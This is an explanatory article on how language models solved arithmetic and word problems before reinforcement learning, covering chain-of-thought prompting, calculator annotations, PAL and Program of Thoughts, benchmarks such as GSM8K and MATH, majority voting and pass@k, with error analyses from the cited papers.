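# Chain-of-thought, program-aided reasoning and distilled tool use: how language models calculated before reinforcement learning

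## What a language model must do to solve a calculation problem

A large language model is a program that continues text. Such models handle ordinary language well but arithmetic much less reliably, and between 2021 and 2024 researchers developed three main ways to address this weakness. In chain-of-thought (CoT) reasoning, the model writes its intermediate steps in ordinary language and does the arithmetic itself. In program-aided reasoning, it writes a program, and running the program gives the answer. In tool-integrated reasoning (TIR), it alternates text, code and the output of that code within one solution, usually after training on solutions that a stronger model wrote. Since about 2025, the usual way to teach tool use has been reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers and does not require example solutions.

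### One token at a time

A model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary based on all the text so far. Software picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the model again, and this process is the same for a seven-digit multiplication as for a line of verse.

The loop never erases anything. A model can correct a mistake later in its output, but early models rarely recovered from one. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) reports that solutions which went off course soon became unrecoverable. Small error rates also compound. *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that gets each addition right 90% of the time. Its chance of a correct total after 50 additions in a row is $0.9^{50}$, about half of one percent.

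The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers set during training. Several methods can get better solutions out of a model, and they differ mostly in whether and how they change the parameters.

Prompting with exemplars does not change the model's weights. An exemplar is a solved example that the user puts before the new question, and the model continues the pattern. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) writes such a prompt as $\langle x_1 \cdot y_1\rangle \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, \langle x_k \cdot y_k\rangle$, a string of questions $x$ with their answers $y$, followed by the question to be solved. A handful of exemplars is enough. For *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) wrote eight by hand and used the same eight for almost all their word-problem tests. *Reasoning with Large Language Models,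 a Survey* (Plaat, Wong and colleagues, 2024) places prompting last in its sequence of stages, when training is over and someone is using the model.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does change the parameters. The trainer collects problems $q$ with worked solutions, each a sequence of tokens $t_1 \dots t_K$, and adjusts the parameters to make this sum smaller:

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log P(t_k \mid q, t_1, \dots, t_{k-1})$$

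This training makes the example solutions more probable. When the examples show behaviour to copy, researchers call it imitation. The content of the examples matters a good deal. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, on school word problems. It solved 20.6% of the test problems when trained on full solutions and 5.2% when trained to give only the answer.

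Distillation fine-tunes a student model, usually a smaller one, on solutions that a teacher model writes. This costs much less than paying people to write them, but the training data include only what the teacher happened to write, and usually only its correct attempts.

Outcome-reward reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model without example solutions. The model attempts each problem many times, a checker compares its final answers with the known one, and the update makes successful attempts more probable and failed ones less so. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a change from mimicking fixed solutions to discovering a policy, which includes deciding whether to use a tool at all. However, a reward on the final answer also reinforces attempts that were correct by luck. In one problem used by Wei and colleagues, 36 penguins are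 sunbathing, a third of them go swimming, another third go into a cave, and the question is how many remain. The model worked out that 12 had gone into the cave and gave 12 as its answer, which happens to be correct. Wei and colleagues found at most two such accidents in the 50 correct solutions they read, but those problems had free numerical answers, and lucky answers are much more likely with multiple choice.

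### Formulation and calculation

Dan plants 3 rose bushes. Each bush has 25 roses and each rose has 8 thorns. How many thorns are there?

Solving this problem requires formulation, which is deciding to compute $3 \times 25 \times 8$, and calculation, which is working out that the result is 600. LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, formulated the problem correctly but miscalculated, writing that $3 \times 25 \times 8 = 300$. A model that wrote $25 \times 8 = 200$ and stopped would make a formulation error, because its arithmetic would be correct but its answer would be the number of thorns on only one bush. A pocket calculator would fix LaMDA's error but not the formulation error.

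Models often make formulation errors. Cobbe and colleagues give a problem about a kennel with 3 German Shepherds, which eat 5 kilograms of food a day each, and 2 bulldogs, which eat 3 kilograms each. Asked how much food the dogs need in a week, a fine-tuned GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters computed $5 \times 7 = 35$ and $3 \times 7 = 21$, added them, and answered 56. The correct answer is 147 kilograms. The model's arithmetic was right, but it counted only one dog of each breed.

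Whether calculation errors or reasoning errors are more common depends on the model and the numbers. Wei and colleagues sorted 50 wrong solutions by LaMDA to grade-school problems and found that 4 (8%) had only arithmetic errors, which a perfect calculator would have corrected. The other 46 had a missing step, a number in the wrong place or a misreading of the question, and 17 of them (34% of the total) also had arithmetic errors. The sample was small and came from one old model on problems with easy numbers. Calculation errors make up a larger share when the numbers are bigger.

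The two jobs are also less separate than they appear in the roses example. A solver can answer a counting problem with a formula or by listing every case. Choosing between these methods is part of formulation, because it is a decision about what to compute, but it also determines how much calculation there will be and whether anyone could do it by hand.

### The interpreter and the trajectory

An interpreter is software that runs code and returns its output, or an error message if the code fails. In the work described here, the code is nearly always Python. Each piece of code the model sends to the interpreter is a tool call.

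The notation for a solution with tool calls comes from Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *ToRA*. A rationale $r$ is a passage of reasoning in ordinary language, $a$ is a piece of code, and $o$ is the output. The model reads the problem and writes $r_1$. If $r_1$ already contains a final answer, the process stops. If not, the model writes $a_1$, the interpreter runs it, and software pastes $o_1$ into the text, so that the model has the result in front of it when it writes $r_2$. This repeats until an answer appears or the solution reaches a limit on the number of rounds. The full record is the trajectory:

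$$\tau = r_1 a_1 o_1 \dots r_{n-1} a_{n-1} o_{n-1} r_n$$

For Dan's roses a short trajectory would be:

- $r_1$: There are 3 bushes with 25 roses each, and each rose has 8 thorns.
- $a_1$: `print(3 * 25 * 8)`
- $o_1$: `600`
- $r_2$: There are 600 thorns in total.

The model writes every part of this except $o_1$. Chain-of-thought is the special case with only $r$, and program-aided reasoning in its original form is a single $a$ whose output $o$ is the answer. The interpreter does the calculation, but the model must still formulate it. If the model had mistakenly written `print(25 * 8)`, the interpreter would have output `200` with no error message.

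### Three tests

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that Cobbe and colleagues commissioned from human writers, with about 7,500 for training and the rest for testing. Each problem takes 2 to 8 steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve them all. The numbers are small, and Gao and colleagues cite a count in which half are whole numbers from 0 to 8. GSM8K therefore mainly tests formulation, and a method that improves only calculation has limited room to raise the score. Contractors who re-solved a sample still disagreed on 1.7% of the problems, so a score much above 98% means little.

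*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced a harder benchmark, MATH. It has 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, 5,000 of them for testing, in seven subjects and at five levels of difficulty. Every solution ends with its answer in a marked box, so a program can grade it by comparing strings, with allowances for equivalent ways of writing the same number. The language models of 2021 scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. Writing out a solution before the answer lowered their accuracy, although a year later chain-of-thought improved models' accuracy. The researchers also gave university students an hour to solve 20 of the problems without a calculator. A student who disliked mathematics solved 8, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18, missing the other two because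 of arithmetic errors.

AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for students who did very well in an earlier round. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) sets 15 questions to be solved in three hours. Each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so blind guesses are almost always wrong and grading is easy. The two versions each year, AIME I and AIME II, have 30 problems in total, so each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. For a model that solves about half of them, the standard error of one run is around 9 points, compared with 0.7 points on the 5,000 test problems of MATH. A lead of three or four points on one year's AIME is a difference of one problem, which is almost no evidence that one method is better than another.

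### One answer, a vote, or any of k

A score also depends on how software picks the tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so a problem gets the same solution every time. Sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less probable ones. Sampling the same problem again gives a different solution and perhaps a different answer.

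Majority voting uses that variety. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 chains of thought per problem, discarded the reasoning and kept the most frequent final answer. With PaLM, a Google model of 540 billion parameters, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56.5% under greedy decoding to 74.4%. They reasoned that correct solutions reach the same answer even by different routes, while mistakes lead to many different answers. Weighting each vote by the model's own probability for the solution gave 74.1%, no better than an unweighted vote, because the model assigned similar probabilities to correct and incorrect solutions. Voting fails when most samples make the same mistake. For example, if most forget to multiply by the number of bushes, the vote selects the wrong answer, 200.

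pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled solutions is correct. Measuring it directly with $k$ samples is noisy, so Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, draw a larger number $n$, count the correct ones $c$, and compute the chance that a random choice of $k$ among them includes a correct one:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

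This is the value for one problem, and the reported score is the average over all problems. Suppose a model samples ten solutions to the rose problem. Two give the correct answer, 600, four give 200, and the rest give different wrong numbers, each appearing once. Then pass@1 is 20%, and pass@5 is $1 - 56/252$, or 78%. (The shortcut $1 - 0.8^5$ gives 67%, and estimates made this way are too low on average.) The majority vote is 200, which is wrong.

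Pass@k measures how often a model reaches a right answer within $k$ tries, given someone who already knows which answer is right. It can be much higher than accuracy on a single try. Codex, the OpenAI model that Chen and colleagues built by fine-tuning GPT models on public code, solved 28.8% of 164 short programming tasks with one sample and 70.2% with a hundred. When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the same solutions for many passes, its accuracy with one guess kept rising while its accuracy with a hundred guesses fell sharply. They attributed this to overconfidence and poor coverage of the possible solutions. Testing whether imitation narrows the range of solutions a model can produce therefore requires pass@k for large $k$, since accuracy on a single try can hide the loss.

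### The order of the methods

- In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues marked the sums inside their training solutions so that a calculator could fill in the results.
- In 2022 Wei and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting, and in November of that year two groups published program-aided versions, PAL and Program of Thoughts (PoT).
- In 2023 Gou and colleagues trained the ToRA models on tool-using solutions by GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time.
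- From 2025 RL with an interpreter in the loop took over, in systems such as ReTool and SimpleTIR. Hu and colleagues date the wider turn to reward-driven tool use from 2024.

In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues extrapolated that a model would need about $10^{35}$ parameters to score 40% on MATH. Two years later, a ToRA model with 34 billion parameters scored 50.8%. In Chen and colleagues' Program of Thoughts experiments, GPT-4 scored 97.2% on GSM8K by writing programs, which is close to the highest score that test can measure. The models of 2026 are far stronger than GPT-4 was.

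## Reasoning in text alone: chain-of-thought prompting

Chain-of-thought prompting requires no training and no software beyond the model itself. Wei and colleagues used it in four steps:

1. Write a few exemplars. Each has a question, a solution in short sentences, and a last sentence in a fixed form, such as "The answer is 6."
2. Put the new question after them.
3. Let the model continue the text, taking the most probable token each time.
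4. Read off the number that follows "The answer is".

In one exemplar, a grove has 15 trees, and after workers plant more it has 21. The solution states both counts, subtracts, and gives 6. The comparison condition, standard prompting, uses the same questions with only the final answers. In another problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 after answer-only exemplars, but after worked exemplars it wrote that $23 - 20 = 3$ and $3 + 6 = 9$, which is right.

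Wei and colleagues tested three possible explanations for this improvement on LaMDA with 137 billion parameters, which solved 6.5% of GSM8K with standard prompting and 14.3% with chain-of-thought. To test whether the extra computation allowed by extra tokens was enough, they had the model write a row of dots before the answer, and it solved 6.4%. To test whether the worked exemplars merely helped the model recall relevant knowledge, they put the reasoning after the answer, and it solved 6.1%. When the model wrote only an equation before the answer, it solved 5.4%. The improvement therefore depended on writing the intermediate steps in words before the answer.

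In one problem, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of table tennis and 25% more in the second 20 minutes. When LaMDA wrote only an equation, it gave $4 + 20 \times 0.25 = 6$, which takes 25% of the minutes instead of the points. It also miscalculated, because $4 + 20 \times 0.25$ is 9, which happens to be the right answer. With a chain of thought, LaMDA worked out 5 points for the second period and added them to the first 4.

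### Results by model size

These are the GSM8K scores from 2022, in percent:

| Model | Parameters | Standard prompting | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 2 billion | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
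| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |
| Codex | 175 billion | 19.7 | 63.1 |

Chain-of-thought lowered the scores of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, which wrote fluent solutions that made no sense. It about tripled the scores of the largest models. The gain also depended on how many steps a problem took. PaLM 540B scored 94.1% with or without it on a set of one-step problems, but went from 42.2% to 94.7% on a multi-step set.

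With eight handwritten examples in its prompt, PaLM scored 56.9%. This is roughly level with the 55% that Cobbe and colleagues had reached by fine-tuning GPT-3 on the thousands of GSM8K training problems and adding a verifier, a second model that ranks 100 sampled solutions.

The size threshold is specific to the models of 2022 and how developers trained them. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from the reasoning of a much larger one. It solved over half of a set of problems from MATH when given up to four attempts.

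The wording of the worked solutions in the prompt mattered fairly little for arithmetic. Three of the researchers independently wrote solutions for the same eight questions, and LaMDA scored 14.3%, 15.5% and 17.6% with them. With a deliberately terse version it scored 11.1%, still well above standard prompting. Other tasks were more sensitive to wording. On a puzzle about tracking coin flips, one writer's exemplars gave 99.6% and another's 71.4%. For reversing a list of five items, two of the researchers could not write a prompt that worked, but a third wrote one that worked perfectly.

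### What the wrong solutions looked like

Of LaMDA's 50 wrong solutions, 4 needed only a calculator. Wei and colleagues sorted the other 46 by the smallest change that would make each one correct:

- 8 had the right words but a wrong number in an equation. Jill teaches 35 hours a week and coaches 15 hours a week, for 50 weeks a year. LaMDA computed her coaching hours as $15 \times 30$, using her hourly pay of \$30 in place of the number of weeks.
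- 11 lacked one step. One recipe has 20 instructions and another has twice as many. LaMDA found that the second has 40 and gave 40 as the total.
- 27 needed substantial rewriting, nearly always because the model had misread the situation. Gretchen has 110 coins, with 30 more gold than silver. LaMDA subtracted 30 from 110, called the result the silver coins, and concluded that she has 30 gold ones. Eight of these 27 solutions were also incoherent, with statements that contradicted each other or basic facts.

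Larger models made fewer errors of all these kinds. Wei and colleagues read 45 wrong solutions by PaLM 62B and found 20 misreadings, 18 missing steps and 7 other errors. PaLM 540B solved a good share of the problems in each group. One problem asks how many 6-inch pieces can be cut from 4 feet of wire. The smaller model multiplied 4 by 6, and a calculator would not have helped because the arithmetic was correct. The larger model converted the wire's length to 48 inches and divided by 6.

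### Why long calculations fail

The earlier example of 50 additions used the formula $p^n$, for $n$ calculations that are each right with probability $p$. The formula assumes that the errors are independent. For three values of $p$ it gives:

| Each addition right | All 50 right |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 60.5% |
| 99.9% | 95.1% |

Small improvements in $p$ therefore matter a lot. A model at 90% is useless for this task and one at 99% is mediocre, although the two would look fairly similar on single additions.

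Independence here means that the chance of an error at one step doesn't depend on what happened at the others, and that no error gets repaired. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested the first condition in *AI-rithmetic*, using models from 2025. They asked each model to add two numbers of equal length and write only the answer, with 100 problems for each length from 1 to 100 digits. Accuracy fell as the numbers grew, and most models made some errors by 20 digits.

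Many of the errors came in columns that add up to 9, where the model carried a 1 anyway, or to 10, where it did not carry. Bie and colleagues call these columns close carries. They took problems with exactly 15 close carries, typically about 75 digits long, and counted how many of the 15 the model got through before its first mistake. The counts were close to what independent errors would produce, especially for Google's open model Gemma 3 27B. Several other models did better than predicted on the last close carry.

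The other common error does not fit the formula. The model shifts one number a few places relative to the other, so nearly every digit of the sum is wrong. This seems to depend on how the tokenizer splits numbers. GPT-5's tokenizer splits digits into groups of three, and the model was noticeably more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three.

Errors can also cause further errors. Liu and colleagues cite experiments by Sinha and colleagues (2025) in which mistakes planted in the earlier text made a model's later steps worse. That would make $p^n$ too high an estimate. In the same experiments, letting the model think at length before answering reduced this effect.

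Self-correction has the opposite effect. If a model gets 10% of its additions wrong but later finds and fixes nine in ten of those errors, only 1% of its additions stay wrong, and its chance of a correct total after 50 additions rises from 0.5% to about 60%. The models of 2022 had little opportunity to correct themselves, because their exemplars worked from question to answer without mistakes or checks and the models did the same. Reasoning models, which developers train with RL to write much longer chains of thought, often check a result and redo it. For these models, $p$ has to mean the chance that a step is right after any corrections, which their accuracy on single sums does not measure.

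### A calculator inside the text

The first repair is older than chain-of-thought prompting. In the GSM8K training solutions, Cobbe and colleagues put a machine-readable copy of each sum in double angle brackets. A line about Natalia, who sold half of 48 clips in May, reads:

`Natalia sold 48/2 = <<48/2=24>>24 clips in May.`

These annotations came from fixed rules and a fine-tuned language model, not from the contractors who wrote the solutions. The automatic annotation missed a fair number of lines.

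During training, the model learns to produce the brackets as it does any other text. During testing, when the model writes `<<48/2=`, software evaluates `48/2` in Python and inserts 24 after the equals sign, in place of whatever the model would have written. The model then continues from there. If the expression causes an error or takes too long to evaluate, the model fills in the number itself.

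This is an early case of tool use learned by SFT. The model learned from examples when to call the calculator and what to send it, and it can get both wrong. In one problem, Jeff and Brad share \$100 and Jeff gets four times as much as Brad. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 correctly reached $5x = 100$ and then wrote `x=<<25=25>>25`. It had done the division itself, wrongly, and sent the calculator only the result, which the calculator returned unchanged, so Jeff's share came out as the full \$100. The model that miscounted the kennel dogs in the previous section also had a working calculator.

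Cobbe and colleagues gave the calculator to all their models, so their scores do not show how much it helped. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2023) measured this in *CALC-X and CALCFORMERS*. They converted seven collections of maths problems, over 300,000 examples in total, to a format in which a closing tag triggers the calculator, and fine-tuned small models with and without the tags. On GSM8K, the tags raised the score of a model with 700 million parameters from 17.0% to 34.2%, and that of one with 3 billion from 19.2% to 39.6%. The exception was AQuA-RAT, a multiple-choice set, where two of the three models gained almost nothing. The training solutions for that set averaged only 1.6 calculator calls, and the models used the calculator inconsistently on its test questions.

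### Why patching finished text helps little

Wei and colleagues tried a fix that needs no training. They let the model finish its chain of thought, ran every equation in it through Python, and used string matching to carry corrected results into later equations. On GSM8K this raised Codex from 63.1% to 65.4%, PaLM 540B from 56.9% to 58.6%, and LaMDA 137B from 14.3% to 17.8%. On ASDiv, a set of simpler word problems, it slightly lowered the scores of the three strongest models.

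The error counts mostly explain this, since a calculator alone would have fixed only 8% of LaMDA's failures. Fixing those would still have raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points, and adding the calculator achieved only half that gain. The estimate is rough because it rests on four solutions, but there are good reasons to expect a shortfall.

In the Program of Thoughts experiments, Chen and colleagues blame the rigid matching, which misses many of the calculations. In one correct solution, for example, LaMDA wrote that James runs "60 meters x 9" and then gave the answer as 540, with no equation for a program to check.

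Patching can also spoil a correct solution. On a problem in which a third of 60 seasonal workers quit, LaMDA wrote `60 - 1/3 = 40`. A human reader understands what this means, and 40 is the right answer, but Python evaluates `60 - 1/3` as 59.67.

A patch is also applied only after the model has written the whole solution, so it can replace a wrong number but not a decision the model based on that number. Under Cobbe and colleagues' scheme, the model has the corrected number before it writes the next sentence.

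The large gains of Kadlčík and colleagues are not a clean measure of this difference, because their models were small and bad at arithmetic. Patching also did wonders for a weak model on easy problems. UL2, a Google model with 20 billion parameters, went from 19.1% to 42.7% on the elementary collection MAWPS. A calculator is worth most to a model that formulates well and calculates badly, and by 2022 the best models were no longer far out of balance on numbers as small as GSM8K's. (GSM-Hard, a version with much larger numbers, leaves more for it to fix.)

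### What a majority vote can fix

Majority voting improved chain-of-thought accuracy far more than the patch did. Besides the gain for PaLM, Wang and colleagues found that it raised accuracy on GSM8K for three other models, with the stronger models gaining more percentage points. Codex rose from 60.1% to 78.0%, LaMDA from 17.1% to 27.7%, and UL2 from 4.1% to 7.3%.

A vote can correct mistakes in setting up a problem as well as in calculation, as long as the mistakes differ from sample to sample. The right answer only has to be the most common one, even if it falls short of a majority. If it appears in 30% of samples and no wrong answer appears in more than 10%, a vote over many samples is nearly always right. But if most samples share the same misreading, drawing more of them only makes the wrong answer more certain to win.

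Voting also cannot produce an answer that no sample contains. Liu and colleagues gave a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model base-7 multiplication problems with numbers of seven or more digits, and it solved none of them in 32 attempts.

Voting seems to help little with large numbers too. On FinQA, which asks questions about financial reports with figures often in the millions, Chen and colleagues found that a vote over 40 samples raised Codex's score only from 40.4% to 44.4%. They attribute many of the errors to miscalculation. Random miscalculations should differ from sample to sample and lose the vote, so either the samples rarely contained the right figure or they repeated the same wrong ones, and the scores don't show which.

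### How well models calculate in text now

Language models still struggle to multiply large numbers without written reasoning. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that when models must answer with only the number, most solve over 90% of three-digit multiplications, but even frontier models can't solve five-digit ones.

Written reasoning closes most of that gap but uses many tokens. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) found that models without reasoning did very poorly on multiplication and division, and that reasoning models did better but used 5,000 to 30,000 tokens on a single calculation. Using more tokens does not always improve results. In *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), Google's Gemini used 21.3 times as many tokens on its highest thinking setting as on its lowest, but scored lower on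 one group of tasks.

The most demanding recent test is in *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026), which contrasts calculation inside a network with tool use. The test's 220 problems are sums of numbers with 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. Each model could write up to 32,768 tokens per problem. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol solved 217, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 216, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon solved 207. All three got every product right and made errors only on sums of numbers with 300 or 1,000 digits.

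That is a very different $p$ from the one in the 50-additions example. The test had 20 sums of each length, so the sums of the two longest lengths contain 26,000 columns in total. GPT-6.1 Sol's three failures amount to about one uncorrected error per 9,000 columns. Three failures are too few for a precise rate, and a misaligned number is not really a column error. But at roughly that rate, a chain of 50 additions would be right more than 99% of the time, so the best models no longer need a calculator for the arithmetic in an ordinary word problem.

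Smaller and open models do worse. Five open-weight models solved between 149 and 199 of Mohsenvand's problems, failing mostly because they ran out of tokens. Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has under a billion parameters, solved 23 when it answered directly and 3 when it reasoned first. Small models in 2022 also did worse when they reasoned first.

Models also do worse on less familiar arithmetic. Liu and colleagues tested eight open reasoning models on numbers of up to 10 digits, with 32 attempts at each problem. The models solved every base-10 addition problem at least once, but failed every attempt on 40% of the base-7 multiplication problems. One 7-billion-parameter model left 6% of problems unsolved with three-digit numbers and 74% with four-digit numbers.

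The remaining errors are hard to spot. GPT-6.1 Sol's three wrong sums were complete answers, well within the token limit, and looked just like its right ones. Mohsenvand also proves that when each step can read the earlier steps, as in a chain of thought, no finite set of tests can guarantee correct results at every length. The guarantee becomes possible if each step reads only a small, fixed-size window. Mohsenvand trained Qwen3.5-0.8B to do written arithmetic three cells at a time, with ordinary software moving the window, and checked it on all 2,446 windows that could occur. The model then solved all 220 problems.

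## Writing the solution as a program: PAL and Program of Thoughts

Python computes exactly with whole numbers of any length, so the simplest way to stop a language model from miscalculating is to have Python do the calculation. Cobbe and colleagues had given their GSM8K models a calculator, but it handled one calculation at a time within a solution written in words. With PAL, Gao and colleagues had the model write the entire solution as a program, and Chen and colleagues did the same shortly afterwards with Program of Thoughts (PoT). Both groups ran most of their experiments on Codex.

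### From question to program

PAL needs no training, only a prompt and an interpreter:

1. Take the questions from an existing chain-of-thought prompt and write a short Python program for each, leaving out the answer.
2. Put the new question after these exemplars and let the model write a program for it.
3. Run that program once, when the model has finished. Its output is the answer.

One exemplar asks how much money Olivia has left if she starts with \$23 and buys five bagels at \$3 each. Its program first stores the 23, the 5 and the 3, one to a line, under the names `money_initial`, `bagels` and `bagel_cost`. Two more lines do the working, and a last one prints `money_left`:

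```python
money_spent = bagels * bagel_cost
money_left = money_initial - money_spent
```

The exemplar contains neither the answer, 8, nor the 15 that Olivia spends. A chain-of-thought exemplar is a triple $\langle x, t, y\rangle$ of question, reasoning and answer. PAL omits the answer, leaving the pair $\langle x, t\rangle$, so a model that continues this pattern doesn't state results and can't get them wrong.

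The variable names describe what they stand for. Python would run the same program with `a`, `b` and `c`, but Gao and colleagues wanted each line of code to correspond to something in the question. A program can also include ordinary sentences as comments, which are lines starting with `#` that Python ignores. On word problems, comments didn't help when the variable names were descriptive, so the exemplars for those problems have almost none.

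Gao and colleagues point out that software could run the program piece by piece and feed each result back to the model, but for simplicity they run it once, at the end. As a result, the model never receives the program's output, even if it is an error message or an impossible answer such as a negative number of loaves.

PoT works the same way but adds a few features. Its programs can use SymPy, a Python library for algebra, so the model can write an equation without having to solve it. One example leads to a cubic equation for an interest rate, and a chain of thought gets the answer wrong. The PoT program declares `interest_rate` as an unknown, builds the equation from named quantities and passes it to SymPy's `solve` function. Programs can also use loops, so a few lines of code can do the 50 additions that a model with 90% accuracy per step would almost certainly get wrong.

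Running a model's code, unlike reading its prose, can do damage, and Chen and colleagues give the example of a program that deletes a directory. They let the programs import only modules on a preset list, but warn that such a blunt restriction could hinder other kinds of task.

### Programs without exemplars, and text around the program

PoT also has a zero-shot version, in which the prompt includes an instruction to write a program but no exemplars. The model then tends to write its reasoning in comments instead of code. To discourage this, Chen and colleagues subtracted 2 from the model's score for the `#` token at every step, before the software turns scores into probabilities. This divides the odds of a comment by $e^2$, or about 7.4, so comments become rarer but remain possible.

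Zero-shot PoT solved 57.0% of GSM8K, against 40.5% for zero-shot chain-of-thought, and led by an average of 12 points across five sets of word problems. The comparison may overstate PoT's advantage because the two methods may have used different models. The chain-of-thought scores are published figures for GPT-3, while the PoT model is identified only by its size, 175 billion parameters, and most of the other PoT experiments used Codex. Codex scored 16 points higher than GPT-3 on GSM8K when both were given exemplars and reasoned in text.

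Some questions need more reasoning after the calculation. One multiple-choice problem is to find when two trains travelling towards each other will meet. The program returns 2.05, the number of hours until the meeting. The answer options are clock times, so the model still has to convert 2.05 hours to 2 hours and 3 minutes and add that to 11 a.m. to get 1:03 p.m. The model learns from the exemplars to end its output with "keep prompting" in such cases. Software then appends the program's result to the question and calls the model again, and the model finishes the reasoning in ordinary language. Chen and colleagues needed this second stage only for AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions.

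Text can come before the program too. Least-to-most prompting has a model split a question into smaller questions and then answer them in order. When Gao and colleagues kept the splitting in words but had Codex answer the smaller questions in code, Codex's score on 500 GSM8K problems rose from 67.2% to 72.8%. Code is convenient here because a later step can use an earlier answer by its variable name instead of copying out the number, as a text solution must.

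### The bakery problem

Gao and colleagues introduce PAL with a word problem about a bakery that bakes 200 loaves. It sells 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and a grocery store returns 6 unsold loaves. The task is to find how many loaves are left.

The chain of thought adds $93 + 39 = 132$, then computes $200 - 132 - 6 = 62$. The right answer is 74, because returned loaves go back on the shelf:

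$$200 - 93 - 39 + 6 = 74$$

This is an odd example for showing the benefit of an interpreter. PAL is meant to rescue solutions whose reasoning is right but whose arithmetic is wrong, and here the arithmetic is correct. The error is in the formulation, which subtracts the 6 instead of adding it. If the model had written `200 - 93 - 39 - 6` in Python, the interpreter would have printed 62.

If PAL does help with problems like this one, it must be because writing a program changes how the model formulates the problem. Perhaps naming a variable `loaves_returned` makes the model more likely to write a plus sign. One example isn't enough to establish this, but the ablations discussed later give it some support.

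### Results on Codex

With the same questions in both prompts, Codex scored as follows, in percent:

| Task | Chain-of-thought | PAL |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 65.6 | 72.0 |
| GSM-Hard | 23.1 | 61.2 |
| SVAMP | 74.8 | 79.4 |
| MultiArith | 95.9 | 99.2 |
| Coloured objects | 86.3 | 95.1 |
| Penguins | 79.2 | 93.3 |
| Dates | 64.8 | 76.2 |
| Object counting | 73.0 | 96.7 |
| Repeat copy | 68.8 | 90.6 |

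SVAMP and MultiArith are sets of short word problems. GSM-Hard is GSM8K with larger numbers. The last five tasks involve little or no ordinary arithmetic.

PAL improves Codex's accuracy on GSM8K modestly, by 6.4 points over chain-of-thought, compared with 2.3 points from running the equations in finished chains of thought through Python. Since the interpreter does not miscalculate, the 28% of problems that PAL still fails must result from bad formulation or faulty code. Majority voting over 40 samples narrows the gap to 2.4 points, with PAL at 80.4% and chain-of-thought at 78.0%, presumably because many arithmetic errors are outvoted.

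A typical object-counting question asks how many vegetables are in a list of two onions, two potatoes, a cabbage, a cauliflower, a lettuce, some furniture and three fridges. The program puts the vegetables in a dictionary with their quantities and sums the values, which gives 7. The model still has to identify which items are vegetables, but it no longer has to keep a running total.

On these tasks, the interpreter helps largely by keeping track of information. In one of the penguin problems, the task is to count the penguins younger than 8 after Bernard is deleted from a table of penguins and their ages. The chain of thought mentions the deletion but still counts Bernard. The program filters him out of a list and takes the length of what remains. In a date problem, Jane turns 16 on 28 February 2017, and the task is to find the date 24 hours later. The chain of thought states that February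 has 28 days but then gives 29 February 2017, which did not exist. Python's calendar functions give 1 March.

So "calculation" has to cover more than sums. It includes any step that follows mechanically once someone has decided what to do, such as removing an item from a list or moving a date forward. (The repeat-copy score deserves less weight than the others. That task has only 32 problems, so PAL's lead of 22 points is a lead of seven problems.)

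### GSM-Hard, and what larger numbers do

To make GSM-Hard, Gao and colleagues replaced one number in each of the 1,319 GSM8K test questions with a random number of up to seven digits. Each replacement changed the right answer, and recalculating all of them by hand would have been too much work, so they used PAL. For the 71% of questions that PAL had already solved, they put the new number into its program and ran it again. For instance, changing Olivia's starting amount from \$23 to \$15,687 in the first line of the program gives a new answer of \$15,672. For the rest, they sampled new programs until one gave the correct answer to the original question. After 100 rounds, 50 questions remained, and they worked out those answers by hand.

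Chain-of-thought accuracy fell from 65.6% on GSM8K to 23.1% on GSM-Hard, while PAL's fell from 72.0% to 61.2%. Putting large numbers in the chain-of-thought examples raised that method's score by only half a point.

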